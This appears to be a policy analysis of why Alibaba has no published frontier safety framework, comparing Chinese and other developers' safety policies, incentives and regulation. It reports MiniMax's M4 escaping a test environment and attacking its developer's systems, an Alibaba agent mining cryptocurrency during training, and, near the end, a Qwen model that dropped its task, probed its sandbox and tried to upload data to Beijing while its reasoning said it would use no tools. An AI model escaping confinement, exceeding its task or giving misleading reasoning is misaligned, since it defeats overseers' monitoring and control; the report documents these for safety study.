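MiniMax reported more alarming results, according to Ma. Its M4 model broke modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It also combined weaknesses to escape from a closed test environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal security in response. It restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions.

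MiniMax tested for dangerous abilities, found them and limited access, which is most of what a framework would have required. But it is not known to have stated in advance which results would lead to which restrictions. Outsiders can't tell whether it restricted everything it should have, or whether it would do the same next time if a competitor were about to launch. Still, M4 is further evidence against the idea that Chinese developers are too far behind to need thresholds.

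Less is known about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers. Ma does not mention it among the companies with new safety restrictions, but that is weak evidence about what it has published. China Economic Review lists ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun among the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis study of published safety results. The study's low disclosure rate is for all nine companies combined, so it can't show that Alibaba is unusually secretive.

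These announcements came within about six weeks, which suggests that the companies were reacting to the same events or to each other. Officials may also have privately asked for restrictions. Most of the companies described what they had done to one model. Doing this gets a company credit for acting and leaves it free to do something different with the next model, a freedom that DeepSeek partly gave up.

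### Mistral, Naver and G42

The absence of a framework is not peculiar to China, since the July 2026 index found no published framework from Mistral either. Mistral is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, neither of which Alibaba has signed.

Mistral may well have a framework that only the EU's AI Office can see, since the Code often allows this. If so, Mistral's customers and outside researchers cannot check the framework's thresholds.

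A framework might force a developer of open-weight models to withhold the weights of any model that crosses a threshold. DeepSeek dealt with this difficulty by setting separate rules for open releases. Mistral and Alibaba also release many open-weight models, but that may not be enough to make frameworks unattractive to them.

Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, published its framework in June 2024, a month after signing the Seoul commitments at a summit that South Korea co-hosted. It planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The framework has no capability thresholds, so a bad result does not lead to a response fixed in advance, but METR still includes Naver in its count.

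G42's framework is closer to the American ones and does include thresholds. G42 also had an unusual reason to reassure foreigners, because Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and its data centers depend on advanced American chips that need export licenses. A public safety policy may have helped it look like a trustworthy partner, though this is an inference from these circumstances.

Naver and G42 have both published frameworks, though neither is usually counted among the leading model developers. This suggests that companies behind the frontier also have reasons to write one.

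### How the cases bear on Alibaba

The table compares each company's record with the possible explanations for Alibaba's lack of a framework. The last column is the most speculative, because most of these companies have not explained their choices.

| Developer | Public record | Explanation it weakens | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Policy with three tiers, December 2026 | Chinese rules prevent publication; open-weight developers can't use thresholds | Companies publish when they see a benefit, such as defending open weights |
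| Z.ai | Signed the Seoul commitments; helped write an industry framework; no known policy of its own | Alibaba would have published if it had signed in Seoul | Chinese developers have faced little pressure to publish |
| Moonshot and Tencent | Limits on the hacking ability of single models | Chinese developers ignore severe risks | Companies prefer measures they can change with each model |
| MiniMax | Reported dangerous abilities in M4 and restricted access | Chinese models are too weak to need thresholds | Companies prefer measures they can change with each model |
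| Mistral | Signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code; no published framework in July 2026 | The absence is peculiar to China | Companies can deal with regulators privately |
| Naver | Framework without thresholds, June 2024 | Only leading developers need frameworks | Attention from a home government encourages publication |
| G42 | Framework with thresholds | Only leading developers need frameworks | Companies publish when they need foreign partners' trust |

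The record up to 2025 fits quite well with the idea that companies publish frameworks because of pressure from governments and partners. All twelve policies in METR's count came from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba had not, though signing did not guarantee a framework. DeepSeek then broke the pattern by publishing a policy without having signed.

A shortage of money or staff is one of the least plausible explanations. Alibaba is much larger than DeepSeek, Naver or G42, already has safety staff and, by its own account, runs internal tests for dangerous abilities. Writing down what it would do if a test found one would take some work, but smaller companies have done it.

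## Does Alibaba see AI risk differently?

Cultural differences don't explain well why Alibaba has no framework. Chinese developers may worry less than American ones about AI causing a catastrophe, or they may be about as worried but think the state should set the limits. Both ideas contain some truth about Chinese AI companies as a group, but Alibaba employees have written about catastrophic risk and have argued that developers see the dangers most directly.

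### What Alibaba has written and said

Alibaba's fullest known discussion of AI risk is a mid-2024 draft paper by two of its employees and two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (roughly, "Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"). Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that countries already agree that frontier AI poses an enormous potential risk to all of humanity, and they call preventing misuse and loss of control the central international issue.

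They use "loss of control" to mean harm from technical defects in systems that people don't fully understand. If developers connect such systems to the physical world, for instance through self-driving cars or robots, the consequences could be unpredictable, untraceable and "catastrophic". This sounds more like a faulty machine causing an accident than a model working against its developers. Their examples of misuse are use by terrorists and extremist groups, and military use.

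They mostly advise patience. They argue that excitement about a new technology can lead governments to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived, and that premature rules could hold the industry back. Some leading experts have proposed red lines for AI systems, such as a system beginning to deceive people. Gu and colleagues respond that science must advance further before anyone can settle what the lines should be and how to enforce them. They conclude that failing to develop AI is the greatest risk.

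They have a point about the science, since a red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But a frontier safety framework is designed for this situation. The developer sets a provisional threshold, tests against it and revises it as knowledge improves, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. If developers waited for the science to settle, they would have no threshold while the uncertainty is greatest.

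Other passages in the draft fit badly with Alibaba's lack of a framework. Gu and colleagues want to encourage all parties to build and implement risk management frameworks for AI. They also write that only the people who develop and apply the technology can directly perceive its risks. They mention the recent Seoul summit, but not the commitments that companies signed there.

The draft shows that some people at Alibaba had thought about catastrophic risk by 2024. It is not company policy, and it doesn't show that Alibaba's leaders agreed with them or gave the subject much weight.

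Alibaba covered much less when it described its own practice later that year. *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024) reports on a seminar where Qian Lei, an Alibaba vice president, explained how the company makes its models safe. Alibaba screens and labels the training data, adds safety material during training, and checks before launch that enough of the model's output passes for each type of risk. After launch, it uses guardrails and daily inspections. Alibaba and a Chinese standards institute also released a report on governing large models, the third year in a row that Alibaba had published such research. Liu's account does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

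Alibaba's staff bring up catastrophic risk when discussing what the world's governments should do, but an executive describing Alibaba's own work doesn't mention it. The company may have seen catastrophic risk as a problem for diplomats while its engineers worked on content safety. That had changed somewhat by November 2026, when Alibaba said it had trained Qwen4-Max to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

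In a speech at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described human-level AI as a starting point and self-improving superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. It also found no public strategy for existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, and gave Alibaba an F in that category.

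Alibaba aims for superintelligence but says little about the dangers. That invites suspicion, though public silence is weaker evidence of a company's views in China than it would be in California. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. Alibaba's leaders could be similarly constrained or have plans they don't discuss, though there is no direct evidence of either.

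### Do Chinese developers worry less?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that several experts long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled". The term is industry slang for being convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is coming and will transform the world. Wu's speech suggests that this description doesn't fit Alibaba, though someone can expect superintelligence without fearing it.

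The best evidence that attitudes differ comes from visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some Chinese safety institutions were paying it more attention. The labs also regard AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", which gives them less reason to expect it to escape human control.

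These are impressions from conversations with mostly unnamed people, and they do not single out Alibaba. But Alibaba's reported measures for Qwen4-Max partly fit these impressions, since they address weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. Graylin and colleagues also expected Chinese officials to be more receptive to proposals about people misusing AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to those about AI escaping control. If Chinese views of AI risk do differ, the difference may be mainly about loss of control.

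Some Chinese scholars write about catastrophic AI risk. The draft by Gu and colleagues cites a 2024 article, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, whose authors include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Their participation is evidence against the idea that a shared culture makes Chinese people indifferent to these risks, though two scholars are too few to show how common the concern is among Chinese experts or whether company executives share it.

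Chinese scientists who speak publicly about AI risk could be saying what foreigners want to hear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers this unlikely as a general explanation. It allows that some may comment on AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Western experts can have the same motive.

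The Chinese state also addresses AI risk. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems and said China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But regulators still focus on content in their daily work, and companies deal with them far more often than they have to respond to a presidential speech.

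### Scientists who distrust developers

Two prominent Beijing scientists show how varied the Chinese debate is. Zeng Yi, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has warned against relying on developers to control themselves. He also sits on the panel that graded Alibaba for the Future of Life Institute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has questioned the motives of American labs.

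Zhu's and Zeng's positions are compatible, since someone who thinks that companies pursue their own interests has reason to distrust both their warnings and their promises. Zhu's doubts could make a Chinese executive reluctant to publish a safety framework, a practice that American labs invented. But Zeng's warning is a reason for outsiders to check what developers do, which is easier when developers have published their thresholds.

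Suspicion of American labs exists outside China too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argued that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse as made-up nonsense. Mistral, Meta and xAI received the same F for existential safety as the three Chinese companies in the index. Meta and xAI have nevertheless published frameworks, so a company can publish one without convincing the institute that it takes existential risk seriously.

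Attitudes also differ among Chinese developers. Z.ai's chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society, mainly because it would take over people's work. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents at an unnamed lab describes taking some cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR.

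### Should a company leave the limits to the state?

The other cultural explanation is about who is responsible for AI safety. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged Alibaba to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and do more of its own safety research. It said that deferring entirely to government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI amounts to "complete passivity".

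The institute used the same words for Z.ai and DeepSeek, so its judgment is more about Chinese developers as a group than about Alibaba. Alibaba is not known to have said that it leaves catastrophic risk to the government. The reviewers seem to have inferred this mainly from the lack of any public strategy.

Alibaba also looks less "passive" given that it helps write the rules. It helped draft the mandatory national standard for labeling AI-generated content and the 2025 standard on testing chatbots. This involvement doesn't necessarily show that Alibaba is more careful. A company that helps draft standards could propose thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Alibaba is not known to have done so.

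In *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, Chen (2026) argues that AI doomsday arguments cause an uproar in the United States and little noise in China because the two countries handle risk through different institutions. American companies hold most of the information about their models, so the public depends on whistleblowers, journalists, courts and Congress to extract it. In China, the state decides how to balance development and safety, ministries turn the risks into duties for companies, and companies must then register and assess their services. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had registered.

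This system has advantages over company promises. Companies that break binding Chinese rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, have a service suspended or lose a license, according to the institute's summary. Anthropic faced no comparable penalty for withdrawing its promise to pause. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Its panel concluded that the credibility of frontier safety can no longer rest on self-governance, and defenders of the Chinese approach agree.

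A public rule also binds competitors, which would largely remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, at least within one country. A government is also a more legitimate judge of how much danger the public should accept than a company that profits from the launch, although Chinese citizens have little say in their government's decisions.

This argument works only where rules exist. For existential safety, the institute lists no binding Chinese law, technical standard or even draft, only speeches and general guidance. A developer that defers to the state on this risk therefore has no binding rules to follow. Gu and colleagues also urge governments not to regulate too early. If governments take that advice and companies wait for governments, neither will set limits.

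Chen acknowledges that outsiders struggle to verify what Chinese companies do in practice, despite the many rules. Regulators can act on a dangerous ability only if someone finds it and tells them. When the ROME agent began mining cryptocurrency during training, Alibaba's own firewall detected it. With a framework, Alibaba would decide in advance what to do after such a discovery and whom to inform, which would help regulators too.

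Alibaba accepted part of this responsibility in 2024 by signing the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which call on companies to disclose how they govern safety and to tell the public about potential risks. It is therefore hard to argue that Alibaba considers such promises improper for a private company. More likely, it prefers promises general enough to leave its decisions open.

### Attitudes that change with circumstances

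Culture is also supposed to be fairly stable, but Chinese AI policy has not been. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that since 2017 it has cycled between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders saw the country's technological and economic position. When they think China is behind, growth becomes more urgent.

Companies may reason similarly. Li Yong, an analyst Chen interviewed, says China focuses on present-day harms because its AI industry is mostly still catching up, which makes extreme risks seem more remote. An American company in the same position might make the same choice. If he is right, concern should grow as Chinese models improve. In the autumn of 2026, MiniMax reported dangerous abilities in its own model and DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks. Both fit his explanation, though pressure from officials could have produced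 the same result.

Some developers at the Shanghai conference gave Graylin and colleagues a more practical explanation. They said American restrictions on advanced chips leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety testing, which makes the labs more likely to cut corners. The argument is self-serving, because the labs also want the chips for other purposes, but testing large models does take a lot of computation. The argument applies less to Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, and writing down a threshold doesn't require chips.

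Habits common to Chinese companies could help explain why none of them had published a framework by the end of 2025. A company used to detailed instructions from regulators may not think of writing its own rules, and its executives may see little to gain from talking publicly about disasters. But DeepSeek presumably shares those habits, and it has since published a policy. Alibaba's internal culture could differ from DeepSeek's, but there is too little public evidence of how Alibaba's leaders think about risk to show this. The differences between the two companies' products and customers are much easier to see.

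## Does publishing no framework serve Alibaba's business?

Publishing no framework has probably served Alibaba's business so far, though the benefit is shrinking. DeepSeek and Alibaba have the same regulators but make money differently. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model. Alibaba is a listed company that sells cloud computing and paid access to its models, so a promise to withhold a model could cost it sales. Alibaba has not said this is why it has no framework, and any account of its commercial motives is an inference from its incentives.

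### How free models bring in paying customers

Alibaba gives away most Qwen models. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that the company had released more than 400 models with open weights by March 2026, ranging from 500 million to 235 billion parameters. Developers who use the free models find faults and suggest improvements, which Alibaba can use in the next version. Companies and universities pick a size that suits them, and some later pay Alibaba Cloud for related services.

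In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, the company's chairman describes the strategy in much the same way, saying that Alibaba makes money because people train, develop and run their models on its infrastructure. Alibaba Cloud's revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled for the ninth quarter in a row. Those figures fit Tsai's account, but they don't show how much of the growth came from open models, because Alibaba Cloud also rents computing power to people who don't use Qwen.

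The free models have spread. Fortune (2026) put Qwen's downloads at 3 billion in August, but it has fewer users than that because one developer may download the same model many times. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor and many Chinese robotics companies have built on Qwen.

Popularity doesn't guarantee income, because someone who downloads Qwen can run it on a rival's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing. According to Geopolitechs, some people inside Alibaba worried that the free models were reducing sales of paid access. ByteDance, an aggressive competitor in cloud computing, keeps its models closed. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, is unsure whether Chinese companies' open-weight strategies are viable in the long term.

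Alibaba has been adjusting its open-source strategy. In March 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff that the company would stick with open source, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). But the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* described a shift towards models that Alibaba can charge for. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reported that by August, Alibaba was planning to take a share of revenue from the biggest commercial users of its open models. It had not settled on a percentage, and everyone else would still use the models for free.

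### Would a threshold get in the way?

A capability threshold could interfere with this business. Users can remove safeguards from downloaded weights, so keeping a model's weights private may be the only reliable protection once it passes the threshold.

By publishing no framework, Alibaba avoided a possible conflict between its safety policy and its flagship release in August. When the company launched Qwen3.8-Max, it promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*), and it kept the promise. If Alibaba had also published a threshold for cyberattacks, and a late test had put the model above it, the company would have had to disappoint developers or publicly break its own safety policy.

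But Qwen3.8-Max was an exception. Max is Alibaba's label for its top models, and most of them have been closed. Qwen3-Max, released in 2025, was closed, and so was Qwen3.7-Max, the last version before Qwen3.8-Max and the subject of *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model with downloadable weights, though that version handles only text. Qwen4-Max, launched in November, is closed again. Alibaba had opened only one Max model before it, three months earlier, so Stan's contrast between Qwen4-Max and "earlier Qwen flagships" wrongly gives the impression that Alibaba had ended a long tradition.

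This record weakens the argument that Alibaba avoids thresholds to protect open weights. The smaller models whose weights it regularly releases are the least likely to cross a threshold, and it usually keeps its strongest models closed. A rule that applied only to open releases might have affected just one flagship.

Alibaba seems more likely to have closed Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons than for safety. It wanted more revenue from its models. The company announced new safety training at the same launch, which gave it an obvious chance to present the closure as a safety measure, but there is no public record that it did. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports only that the model is not open weight and that smaller versions will follow soon. In July, leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's more closed approach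 to certain models was a business decision, not a technical or political one. They said this before Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max and then closed its successor, so it is indirect evidence about Qwen4-Max.

A framework would make it easier to tell why Alibaba keeps a model closed. If Alibaba said which test results would rule out an open release, and then kept a model closed even though it had passed, developers would know the reason was money. Alibaba is still working out how much to give away, so it may prefer not to reveal that reason.

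### Speed and price

Alibaba also competes in a crowded market. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. That number may be falling. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models on display at the Shanghai conference in July than the more than 100 shown the year before. The remaining developers have good reason to fear falling behind.

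Alibaba competes heavily on price. It charges overseas customers $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, 25% less than the $2 and $6 it charged for Qwen3.8-Max three and a half months earlier. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the new model also needs up to 35% fewer tokens for the same work on Alibaba's internal test of office tasks. Stan reports that the average cost of a task on another internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, lists aggressive pricing among the reasons Chinese AI is spreading abroad.

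A framework could make it harder to compete this way. Thorough tests might delay a launch while a rival takes customers, and monitoring adds to the cost of every request. Qwen4-Max went from a limited preview to general release in five days, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba may have finished its safety tests before the preview, but the schedule left little time to act on what the first users found. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause, even though it was ahead of most of its rivals. The pressure is probably greater on a mid-ranked company.

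Computing power is another constraint, because chips running safety tests can't be used to catch up with competitors. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of limited resources. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

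For Qwen, though, the shortage is partly Alibaba's own choice. In March, members of the Qwen team asked management why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when their own team didn't have enough. Zhou Jingren, then the cloud division's chief technology officer, blamed "several historical factors", according to Cheng. Alibaba could set aside some of the chips it rents out and use them for testing, but it would lose some sales.

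Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a large American developer could match the work of two outside testing organizations for about $25 million a year. It compares this with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6, so testing would cost at most about a thousandth as much as training.

That ratio doesn't carry over to Alibaba, because Qwen is much cheaper to train. The first stage of training for Qwen4-Max took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, if Alibaba used as much text as it did for Qwen3. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

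1.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 10 million chip-hours, or about $21 million

On these rough assumptions, a year of testing on the American scale would cost more than the main training run. The comparison exaggerates the burden, since the $21 million leaves out salaries, experiments, failed runs and later training, and one year's testing budget would cover several models. But it suggests why a manager responsible for Qwen's budget might consider the cost of testing large enough to matter.

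For Alibaba as a whole, $25 million is a small cost, and far less than the largest fine it could face under the EU AI Act. If Alibaba tests for dangerous capabilities, as it told Reuters, it already bears some of this cost. Employees of AI developers told Astral Codex Ten that the larger burden comes from things like added complexity and personnel, and Qwen has few people to spare. Cheng puts its core team at slightly more than 100 people, compared with close to 2,000 on ByteDance's equivalent team.

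### A year of reorganization

A framework also needs someone senior enough to delay a launch, and for much of 2026 it was unclear who that would be. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in early March as Alibaba prepared to split the team into separate units for different stages of training and types of model. Lin had argued for bringing those stages closer together. The head of post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, left the same day. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) reports that Alibaba assigns different teams to the same high-stakes project, and that Lin had been in such a contest. This competition gives teams another reason not to volunteer for delays.

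Wu then took direct charge of a new business group that included Qwen. In a memo quoted in The Standard's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI focused business group*, Wu promised to "preserve the agility that lets us move fast". CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reports that Alibaba set up a technology committee in April, led by Wu, with Zhou as chief AI architect and head of the model unit. DIGITIMES reports that Alibaba consolidated its AI teams again in June.

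The turmoil can explain at most a recent delay, because Alibaba had no framework in 2024 or 2025 either, when Lin's team was intact. The new structure may make a framework easier to adopt, since Wu now leads both the business group and the committee and could have the committee rule on test results. But Wu would then be responsible for both selling the products and judging their safety. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness.

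### Trouble with Washington and Beijing

An announcement that Qwen had crossed a dangerous threshold would be news in two capitals, and Alibaba has reasons to be nervous about both.

The US government alleges that Alibaba has ties to China's military, which Alibaba denies. Graylin and colleagues report that Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against American designations they consider unjustified, and that their Chinese contacts most often asked for removal from US sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Chinese labs still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they access through partners outside China. If Alibaba declared that Qwen could carry out serious cyberattacks, American officials who want to cut off that access would have a new argument.

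The US government has acted against an American developer too. Because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, the White House created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", in a phrase quoted by ChinaTalk. In June 2026 a US order suspended Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released with safeguards. Fortune describes the measure as a brief ban on overseas access. An Alibaba executive could conclude that being open about dangerous abilities makes restrictions more likely, and that a Chinese company would get less sympathy than Anthropic did.

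Publishing no framework gives Alibaba only limited protection, however. American government testers have already evaluated models from three of its Chinese rivals. They could also test Qwen, and Alibaba would then have to respond to their findings. The order against Fable 5 was also short-lived and concerned the model's capabilities, and there is no sign that Anthropic would have avoided it by having no framework.

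Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to Graylin and colleagues, these included some models that developers had not yet released. Lab leaders said at the time that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. To explain the discrepancy, Graylin and colleagues suggest that the labs may not have heard about the plan, that officials may have disagreed about it, or that it may have been narrower than a general move to closed models.

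The draft that followed on 16 October fits the third explanation best. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreign customers could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

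If Alibaba published thresholds, officials could use them to decide which models to restrict, and a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had rated as dangerous would be an easy candidate. Restrictions could hurt Alibaba because Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on foreign demand. But this is speculation about how officials would behave, and the draft doesn't affect Alibaba's main way of selling Qwen4-Max abroad. The draft also doesn't explain the closed weights well, since Moonshot still plans to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro under the same draft.

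MiniMax has since provided a better test of how Beijing reacts. The abilities it reported in its M4 model are far more alarming than anything Alibaba has disclosed about Qwen. No punishment has been reported so far, and the state-run Global Times held MiniMax up as an example of responsible behavior. An academic Ma interviewed there described the new restrictions as evidence of Chinese companies' "transparency and responsibility". MiniMax may have helped itself by offering M4's restricted abilities only to research institutions inside China, which Alibaba could also do.

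### Customers, investors and competitors

Even if a framework were inexpensive and politically safe, somebody would have to want it, and there is little public evidence that Alibaba's customers have asked for one. Many developers chose Qwen because it is free, comes in many sizes and is easy to adapt, and a safety framework wouldn't improve any of these.

Investors have rewarded new capabilities. Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in premarket trading in New York on the day it announced Qwen3.8-Max, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). A one-day rise is weak evidence of what shareholders value, and nobody has measured how they would respond to a safety policy. But after that rise, executives would probably not want to postpone the next launch.

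Alibaba's closest rivals have not put it under much pressure either. In SemiAnalysis's study of published safety results, the four large Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) had published results for 2% of their releases, and the five Chinese start-ups (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai) for 6.3%.

Counting small variants as separate releases may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain all of it. The two rates fit the study's totals, as China Economic Review gives them, only if the start-ups published about 20 of the 31 results and the large companies about 11. The start-ups therefore disclosed more results in total, from fewer models and with far less money.

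One possible reason is that start-ups have to persuade strangers to trust them, while a company like Alibaba already has contracts with thousands of businesses. The figures aren't enough to confirm this, because a single start-up might account for most of the 20 results, and SemiAnalysis's group average doesn't show how Alibaba compares with ByteDance or Tencent. But they are evidence against the idea that developers disclose more as they get richer.

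### What Alibaba could gain by publishing

The commercial case for a framework rests mainly on foreign and regulated customers, and it has become stronger over the past year.

If Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max in the EU, EU law probably already requires it to do much of the work behind a framework, and turning that work into a public document would take little extra effort. Now that DeepSeek has published a policy, European officials may start to ask why Alibaba, a much bigger company, has not.

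Banks, hospitals and public agencies usually have to examine their suppliers before they buy. A bank's engineers can run an open model on the bank's own computers and test it as they like. Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, so they can test only the version Alibaba serves, which Alibaba can change. I infer that this makes Alibaba's written promises more valuable to careful buyers. But those buyers may care more about where their data goes, especially after Cohere's report that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to Beijing, and a framework about biological weapons wouldn't reassure them on that.

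A framework would do little about the American allegations, which concern Alibaba's relationship with the military. It might help slightly by giving the company something to show officials who worry about what Qwen can do. It would be more useful if someone used a Qwen model in a serious attack. Alibaba would then have to explain what it had tested for and why it had judged the release acceptable, and an explanation written beforehand would be more convincing.

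DeepSeek has also removed the risk of going first. Before December, a Chinese company that published thresholds could not know how officials, developers or the press would react. DeepSeek has now published them while restating its support for open weights, and the state press has responded favorably. The reaction could still change when DeepSeek first withholds a model developers expected.

Alibaba could limit the effect on its business by starting with a threshold for open releases only, such as the smaller Qwen4 models it has planned. This would not affect sales of Qwen4-Max, and most of the small models would probably pass. Developers would lose a model only if Alibaba's own tests showed it was too dangerous to release openly.

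## What does the absence mean for trust in Qwen?

The lack of a framework matters little for many ordinary uses of Qwen. A company that wants a model to summarize contracts can test how well the model does this and keep it away from anything it could damage. The missing framework matters more to people who would suffer if someone used a Qwen model in an attack, and most of them will never choose or test a model.

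Someone who asks whether Qwen is trustworthy may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Is this model safe enough for my use?
2. Would Alibaba detect a dangerous capability in a new model?
3. If it did, would it act?
4. Would it tell anyone?

Outside testing can largely settle whether a model suits a particular use, but it reveals much less about Alibaba's conduct. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, for example, they learned what the model could do, but not whether Moonshot had known this before the release or whether it would have delayed the launch. A framework deals directly with the developer's conduct, so it bears on the other three questions.

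### An attempted upload to Beijing

The best-known outside test of a Qwen model comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, which published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* on 26 October 2026. Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose weights Alibaba had released in August as a preview of the Qwen4 design. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million.

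Cohere ran the model in a sandbox, a test environment with no internet access. Cohere used CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule to detect a common type of attack, in which curl, a file-transfer tool, downloads a malicious script that the computer then runs. The model could run commands in a terminal.

Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, but the sandbox blocked the upload. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the string contained none of the information the model had just gathered.

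Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. That may be the most useful finding, because some companies supervise agents by reading their reasoning, and here the reasoning would have reassured them. Cornelißen quotes Cohere's summary that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary". The reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never happened. According to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), Cohere sees that fault in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first replies but has not been able to connect it to the upload.

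Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere repeated the task. There could still be up to 100 such attempts a week in a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week. Buyers would probably not see the behavior in their own trials. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

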